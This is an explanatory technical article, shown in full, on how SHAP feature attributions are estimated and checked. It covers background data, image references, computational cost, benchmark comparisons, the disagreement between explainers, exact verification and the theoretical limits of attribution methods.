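Other methods estimate the conditional expectation by regression, because it is the prediction of $f(X)$ from the present features that minimizes expected squared error. This can mean training a separate model for every coalition, which takes 1,022 models for ten features, excluding the empty and full coalitions. Alternatively, one model can learn all coalitions from copies of the data with different features hidden, but the number of copies grows just as fast with the number of features.

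Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN to avoid the repeated training. TabPFN is a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes the training data as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the rest, it was slightly worse than the best method but much faster. It did best when the model being explained was smooth.

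TabPFN doesn't reduce the number of coalitions, and the tests used datasets small enough that every coalition could be evaluated. The version that hides features in copies of the data was limited to 50,000 rows in total, which leaves about 197 rows per coalition with eight features but would leave only one or two with 15.

However, conditional estimation isn't always slower. According to Aas and colleagues, their combined method takes no longer than ordinary Kernel SHAP if the user fixes $\sigma$ in advance, as they did in the test with skewed features. Choosing $\sigma$ from the data is the slow part.

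### How many background rows

Under the marginal expectation, an attribution is an average over background rows, so a small sample makes it uncertain. Merrick and Taly estimate this uncertainty by computing the attribution against each background row separately. If these attributions have a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ rows, an approximate 95% confidence interval is their mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$.

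In a model of bicycle rentals, using 100 random background rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Making the first interval that narrow would take about 100 times as many rows, or 10,000. Yet the official implementation of Kernel SHAP at the time displayed a warning when users supplied more than 100.

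If the explainer also samples feature orders, drawing a new order with each row lets the same formula cover both sources of error.

These figures come from a tree model with five features, so they don't show how many background rows a neural network needs. The method also works for Deep SHAP, which computes separate attributions for each background row, and their spread shows whether the sample is large enough. The interval doesn't include the error from DeepLIFT's approximation, which adding rows doesn't remove.

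### Which background rows

A larger sample doesn't help if it represents the wrong comparison. Merrick and Taly recommend deciding first what to compare the input with. They explained why a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default risk of 0.28, once compared with all applicants and once with only those it accepted:

| Background data | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
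|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The model rejected 85% of applicants, so comparing this applicant with all applicants mostly means comparing them with other rejected people. That comparison suggests that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection. The accepted applicants are a better comparison group for someone who wants to know what separated this applicant from them.

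Drawing each feature uniformly from its whole range can be worse. Merrick and Taly tried this for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other features almost nothing, although that person, like over 90% of the people in the data, had no capital gains. Uniform sampling gave nearly every reference a large capital gain, so the explanation compared an ordinary person with very unusual ones.

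If no comparison is obvious, grouping the background rows by the attributions they produce can show differences that a single average hides. For the same person, one group with 55% of the rows gave attributions close to zero because the people in it resembled the person being explained. In another group, with only 2% of the rows, education had an attribution of −0.47, while its average over all rows was −0.01.

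### Black, blurred and averaged images

A pixel that equals its reference gets no attribution, so a single reference image determines which pixels can appear in the explanation.

For example, suppose a model adds up the brightness of five pixels in a row, with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Each pixel's attribution is its brightness minus its reference brightness. The blurred reference below replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels at the edges.

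| Reference | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Blurred | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average grey (all 1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A black reference gives dark pixels no credit. A blurred one highlights only the edges, so the inside of a large, evenly coloured object seems irrelevant. A grey one gives credit to both dark and bright pixels but none to grey ones. In a photograph, using the average of the training images as the reference likewise gives no credit to any pixel close to the average colour.

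A blurred reference also changes with the image. A network may still recognise a blurred beach by its colours, which leaves little of the prediction to explain. So two images with the same prediction can have very different total attributions.

Merrick and Taly note that other methods use a reference meant to be neutral, with no information in it, such as a black image. This example suggests that no single image is neutral for every input. Using many real images as background data avoids favouring one colour, but the mixed images are still unrealistic, because an image that takes half its pixels from one photograph and half from another looks like neither.

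### When a feature can be discarded

Many researchers average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and drop the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail when SHAP values are computed with the marginal expectation. They construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring.

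A smaller example is possible with three rows of data, (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the model $f=x_1(6x_2-5)$. The outputs for these rows are −1, 1 and 0, so the model returns $x_1$ every time. To explain the output of 1 at (1, 1), use all three rows as background data:

- With no features present, the average output is 0.
- With only $x_1=1$ present, the outputs are 1, 1 and −5, with an average of −1.
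- With only $x_2=1$ present, the outputs are −1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.

If $x_1$ comes first, it changes the average from 0 to −1. If it comes second, it changes it from 0 to 1. These changes cancel, so its Shapley value is 0 and $x_2$ gets all the credit. The same happens at (−1, 1), and at (0, 0) both values are 0. The average absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore zero, although the model needs $x_1$ to distinguish the first two rows.

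The cause is the output of −5 at (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by explaining such combinations too. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the values that the features take individually in the data if and only if the model ignores the feature on all these combinations. In the example, the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 0) is −3, which shows that the model depends on $x_1$.

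The fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently before running Kernel SHAP, then average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. In the example, the average for $x_1$ over a large shuffled sample would be about 0.67 instead of 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average on shuffled data limits how much the feature can affect the prediction, even if Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values inaccurately.

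A feature can have a large average even when the model doesn't need it on real data. For $11x_1-10x_2$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, both features have large averages, but replacing either with the other wouldn't change any prediction on real data.

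## Cost, accuracy and agreement of the explainers

Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP approach the exact Shapley values as they evaluate more coalitions. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP need far less computation, but they generally do not converge to the exact values. The table compares all four with DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM for a model with $M$ features and $B$ background rows. "Error" means the distance from exact Shapley values under the marginal expectation or, for Grad-CAM, from the Shapley values of the positions in its layer.

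| Method | Access needed | What receives a score | Source of error | Does more computation remove it? | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | Outputs only | Input features | Too few feature orders | Yes | 2M coalitions per pass, times B |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Input features | Too few coalitions | Yes, without a lasso penalty | Chosen number of coalitions, times B |
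| Deep SHAP | Network internals, with a rule for every operation | Input features | Combining the rules of separate components | No | About B forward and backward passes |
| Gradient SHAP | Gradients | Input features or a layer's activations | Too few draws, and a straight path in place of coalitions | Only the part due to too few draws | One gradient per draw |
| DeepLIFT | Network internals, with a rule for every operation | Input features | As for Deep SHAP, with only one reference | No | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
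| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | Positions in that layer | Slopes averaged over positions and taken only at the input | No | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |

### The cost for a 784-pixel image

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the range of costs among attribution methods at seven orders of magnitude, from one backward pass to a full enumeration of the coalitions. A small image already shows much of this range. Take a network that classifies 28-by-28 greyscale images, with each pixel as a feature and 100 background rows:

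| Explainer | Setting | Calculation | Work for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 10 forward and reverse passes | 10 × 2 × 784 × 100 | 1,568,000 model runs |
| Kernel SHAP | 2M + 2048 coalitions | 3,616 × 100 | 361,600 model runs |
| Deep SHAP | All 100 rows | 100 | About 100 forward and backward passes |
| Gradient SHAP | 200 draws | 200 | 200 gradients |

If the model processes 10,000 images per second, Permutation SHAP would take 157 seconds and Kernel SHAP would take 36. Computing a gradient takes only a few times as long as running the model, so Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP would finish in well under a second.

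The default in SHAP's current documentation is still 200 draws. Ten passes and 100 rows are also common choices. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which benchmarks attribution methods on image classifiers, ran Kernel SHAP with $2M+2048$ coalitions.

The table therefore doesn't show that Kernel SHAP is four times as efficient as Permutation SHAP. Its 3,616 coalitions are enough for two complete passes of Permutation SHAP, with 480 left over. That is fewer than five coalitions per pixel, which is a small sample for either method. Kernel SHAP couldn't even include all 1,568 coalitions with one pixel present or one pixel missing, because only about 500 of the draws would go to them, so it would have to sample coalitions of every size at random.

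Grouping pixels into patches makes the slow explainers practical. With 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, ten passes take 98,000 model runs. But the Shapley value of a patch generally isn't the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with reference (0, 0, 0), grouping the first two features gives the pair a value of 1/2, while their separate values add up to 2/3.

### Sampling error and approximation error

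These are the results for the running example, with unlimited draws for Gradient SHAP:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Every row adds up to the correct total and every method ranks $x_1$ first, so neither local accuracy nor the ranking shows that the shares are right.

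Deep SHAP is off by 0.4 and Gradient SHAP by 0.3. These are approximation errors, which come from how a method divides the output and stay the same however long it runs. Sampling error comes from using only some of the possible orders, coalitions or draws, and it shrinks as the method uses more of them.

Gradient SHAP has both sampling error and bias. Increasing the number of draws from 200 to 20,000 reduces the standard deviation of its attribution for $x_1$ from 0.09 to 0.009, but the attribution is still centred on 0.7 instead of 1.

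Rerunning an explainer with a new random seed shows only its sampling error. Deep SHAP has no sampling error once the background rows are fixed, so it returns (0.6, 0.4) every time, but this repeatability is not evidence that the values are accurate.

The approximation error depends on the model. Both fast explainers are exact for a linear function, and Gradient SHAP is also exact for the three-way product. A small error on one network is therefore weak evidence of a small error on another, so users have to measure the error on the model they want to explain.

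### Tests that remove features

Most published comparisons don't measure this error. They remove the features that an explainer ranks highest and record how the model responds.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and Grad-CAM. The paper's own method, also called FastSHAP, trains a second network to output Shapley value estimates in a single run. The training minimises Kernel SHAP's weighted squared error over many inputs and random coalitions, so it doesn't require known Shapley values.

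They explained ResNet-50 classifiers for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Each explanation ranked the 14-by-14 patches of an image. For 1,000 images per dataset, they ran one test that removed patches from the full image and another that added patches to an empty one, both starting with the highest-ranked. A separate network, trained to handle missing patches, classified the partial images. The exclusion score (for removing patches) and the inclusion score (for adding them) are the areas under the curves of how often this network gave the original label. A good ranking has a low exclusion score and a high inclusion score.

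| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Minutes per 1,000 images (CIFAR-10, Imagenette) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP, missing patches set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 454, 1,090 |
| Kernel SHAP with a surrogate model | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 460, 586 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 5.4, 6.0 |
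| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.4, 0.3 |

Deep SHAP scored within 0.03 of ordinary Kernel SHAP on all four measures. It was 84 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 181 times faster on Imagenette. FastSHAP is even faster, but its explainer network took 694 minutes to train for CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes for Imagenette.

The scores don't show which method is closest to the Shapley values. Grad-CAM, which doesn't estimate Shapley values for image patches, scored better on exclusion than both ordinary Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP. The two versions of Kernel SHAP differ only in their value function. Ordinary Kernel SHAP sets missing patches to zero, while the other version uses a surrogate model trained to predict from incomplete images. This difference changed the CIFAR-10 exclusion score by 0.10, ten times the gap between ordinary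 Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP. The scoring also favours FastSHAP and the surrogate version of Kernel SHAP, because the network that scored the explanations was trained in nearly the same way as the surrogate.

On text, the fast explainers have done worse. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP with integrated gradients on four datasets. It measured how far the prediction falls without the highest-ranked words (comprehensiveness) and how well those words alone preserve it (sufficiency). DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP did worst on both measures in all four datasets, but they took about a tenth of the time of integrated gradients, which used 300 steps. If time is roughly proportional to the number of gradients, Gradient SHAP used about 30 draws, so sampling error may explain part of its poor result. It can't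 explain DeepLIFT's, because DeepLIFT doesn't sample.

The 2026 benchmark used 565 test images and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes images with attention layers. It also tested whether the attributions fell on the object in the image. Kernel SHAP worked with 80 patches. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers, and Routing Game is the method that *Playing the Network Backward* proposes.

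| Method | Attribution inside the object | Highest point on the object | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.17 |

Pixel flipping measures how quickly the class score falls as the highest-ranked 20% of the pixels are removed. Each of the last three methods leads on one measure. Kernel SHAP's lead is partly an artefact. It gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so any overlap between its top patch and the object counts as a hit. When the test used one random pixel from the top region instead, Kernel SHAP fell behind a variant of Routing Game.

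The results for two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were also split. Methods from the Grad-CAM family and methods that query the model scored best on whether the top-ranked pixels lay on the object, while versions of layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on pixel flipping. A user who cares about one of these properties can choose a method by its score, but none of the scores measures closeness to Shapley values.

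### Agreement between explainers

Many people compare explainers by checking whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable between methods.

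Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both explanations, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign as well. The team applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

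The results varied widely:

- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, Kernel SHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position.
- For an image classifier, Kernel SHAP and LIME agreed closely when the features were large image segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. At the level of single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.
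- On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants with seven features, feature agreement for the top five was higher than most of the other measures. This means little, because two random choices of five features out of seven already agree on 71% on average.

Sampling error isn't the main cause of the disagreement between methods, because Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

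This is because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the size of the input or its change. For $10x_1+x_2$ at (1, 20) with reference (0, 0), the slopes are (10, 1) and the contributions are (10, 20), so the two rankings are opposite even though both are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends tracing disagreements to the methods' axioms, value functions or paths, not to how sophisticated their mathematics is.

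Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

Close agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. In the running example, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are within 0.1 of each other, but both are at least 0.3 from the exact values. Their errors are related because DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients give identical attributions in networks with one nonlinear layer.

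*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP on a model that detects arousals in sleep recordings. The methods' rankings of the recording channels had a correlation of 0.93, but this correlation is between overall importances, which can hide differences in single explanations. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse channel second over the whole dataset, yet the two methods' attribution patterns agreed least on that channel.

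*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a network that lets developers control how much explainers disagree about it. This may make explanations easier to use, but the resulting agreement is a poor test of the explainers.

### Closeness to exact Shapley values

Measuring accuracy directly requires reference values that are exact or nearly so. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues obtained them by running Kernel SHAP to convergence. They then counted how many coalitions each method had to evaluate to match FastSHAP's accuracy on datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features:

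| Method | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions | 250–1,000 |
| Random feature orders | 300–1,000 |
| Feature orders with their reverses | 200–500 |

These results favour the approach behind Permutation SHAP more than Musco and Witter's experiments did. In those experiments, the SHAP library's two explainers were about equally accurate. Jethani and colleagues used a different implementation of Kernel SHAP, so the table is better evidence about the value of pairing than about the library's explainers.

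Until recently, exact SHAP values for neural networks could be calculated only for small numbers of features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) increased that number with methods from neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, calculates limits on how much a feature can change the output of any coalition it joins. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the coalitions into those with and those without another feature, then calculates new limits for each half.

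Each half of the first split has a total Shapley weight of 1/2. If the feature adds between 0.1 and 0.3 in one half and exactly 0.2 in the other, its Shapley value must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. The algorithm can stop splitting a group once its upper and lower limits coincide, however many coalitions the group contains. For a linear model, the limits coincide at the first step.

On tabular data with 100 background rows, SHAP's ExactExplainer was faster than VeriSHAP for up to $2^{20}$ coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that, while VeriSHAP found exact values for up to $2^{25}$. VeriSHAP took 34 seconds on one digit image divided into 64 patches, with zero as the reference, despite the $2^{64}$ coalitions, because the output was constant across many of them. But it couldn't find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features alone doesn't predict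 whether it will work.

Boetius and colleagues used these exact values to test estimators on neural networks. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as Musco and Witter had found for tree models. TreeMSR, a version of RegressionMSR, was much less consistent across datasets than its earlier results on tree models suggested.

Exact computation can also be faster than careful estimation. One run of Kernel SHAP is quick but gives no measure of its error. On the Mushroom dataset, 100 repeats at the largest feasible sample size took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

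The main comparisons in *Verified SHAP* don't include Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP, for which exact values would be most useful. The closest evidence comes from Jung and Oh, who found a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.98 between DeepLIFT-based channel weights and near-exact Shapley values. But DeepLIFT passed through only the last few layers of VGG-16 to compute these weights. Jung and Oh warn that its attributions diverge from Shapley values as they pass through more nonlinear layers, so the similarity for pixels may be much lower.

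### What attributions don't reveal about a model

Even an exact Shapley value may not answer the user's question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the decision, and a hospital whether a model responds to a watermark on its X-rays. Both questions are about small changes to one input, but a Shapley value compares that input with background data that may differ greatly from it.

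Suppose a model has one feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. Local accuracy alone then fixes the attribution at $f(1)-f(0)$. These three models all get an attribution of 1 from every SHAP explainer, given enough draws:

| Model, starting from f(0) = 0 | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 throughout | 1 | Output rises |
| Slope 1.25 up to 0.8, then flat | 1 | No change |
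| Slope 1.5 up to 0.8, then slope −1 | 1 | Output falls |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this example to any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means locally accurate. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

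For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, there are two models that respond in these ways but in which the feature has the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution cannot tell these models apart. If such a rule detects a behaviour with probability $p$ in every model that has it, then for some model without the behaviour it raises a false alarm with probability at least $p$, so in the worst case it does no better than random guessing.

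The theorem requires the background data to include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models to contain certain piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

This worst-case result shows that no rule works for every network, but a rule might still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. In one, the model is $ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the background values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The slope is $2a-1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution is $0.4a-1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 2.5. For about 30% of these models, the attribution therefore has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small increase in $x$.

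They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They tested whether the explanations could show if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

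The experiments overstate the problem for the question about direction, because some of the failures come from the prediction rule rather than from a lack of information in the attributions. The rule was to predict an increase if the attribution exceeded a threshold, which fails even for linear models. A linear model's SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so a low-income applicant gets a negative attribution for income even if more income would help. Dividing the attribution by that distance would recover the coefficient. The theorem, however, covers every possible rule.

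*Feature salience* (2026) tested the watermark question directly by applying Gradient SHAP and four other attribution methods to image classifiers trained with watermarks tied to the class, with watermarks balanced across classes, or with none. It concludes that the explanations are driven by how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. A highlighted watermark is therefore not enough to show that a model learned to use it as a shortcut.

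Despite the impossibility results, Shapley values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average background prediction among the features. For linear models, attributions also show the effect of changing a feature, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

For larger changes, users can run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. If a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, five runs at random points detect this with 92% probability, and they never produce false positives. For ten features changing together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000.

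### Choosing an explainer and checking it

The choice depends mainly on the type of model and the number of features:

| Situation | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Linear model or tree ensemble | SHAP's LinearExplainer or TreeExplainer, which use the model's structure |
| Any other model with up to about a dozen features | ExactExplainer |
| Any model with more features, if thousands of coalitions are affordable | Permutation SHAP, or Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions and no lasso |
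| Neural network with thousands of inputs and standard layers | Deep SHAP, after a check against a slower method |
| Differentiable network with layers that Deep SHAP's rules don't cover | Gradient SHAP, after the same check |
| Rough location of the evidence in an image | Grad-CAM if the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, otherwise HiResCAM |
| Effect of one particular change | No attribution method; run the model on the changed input |

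To check Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP, users can compare it with a sampling method on a few inputs:

1. Pick about 20 inputs at random. Use the same background rows for both explainers, and explain the same output, such as the logit of one class.
2. With up to a few hundred features, run Permutation SHAP until two independent runs agree closely. With more, estimate the Shapley values of only ten features per input, some chosen at random and some from the top of the fast explainer's ranking. For each draw, pick a random feature order and a random background row, then run the model with and without the feature. A thousand draws for each of ten features take 20,000 runs, compared with 1,568,000 for ten full passes on the 784-pixel image.
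3. Divide the standard deviation of each feature's draws by the square root of their number to get the standard error of the slow estimate. Repeat Gradient SHAP with several seeds to measure its sampling error too.
4. Compare the attributions themselves, not just their totals or ranks. A difference several times larger than the combined standard error is an approximation error.

In the running example, 1,000 draws give an estimate of 1.00 for the SHAP value of $x_1$, with a standard error of 0.02. Deep SHAP's value of 0.6 is 20 standard errors below that estimate, so the check would reveal the error even though Deep SHAP gets the total and the ranking right.

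The acceptable error depends on the use. Someone looking for the ten most influential pixels can tolerate more error than someone who reports that income lowered an applicant's score by a certain number of points. Even if the fast explainer passes a check on 20 inputs, it could still fail on up to 14% of inputs, at 95% confidence, so it's worth also running the slow explainer on any prediction that will decide something important.
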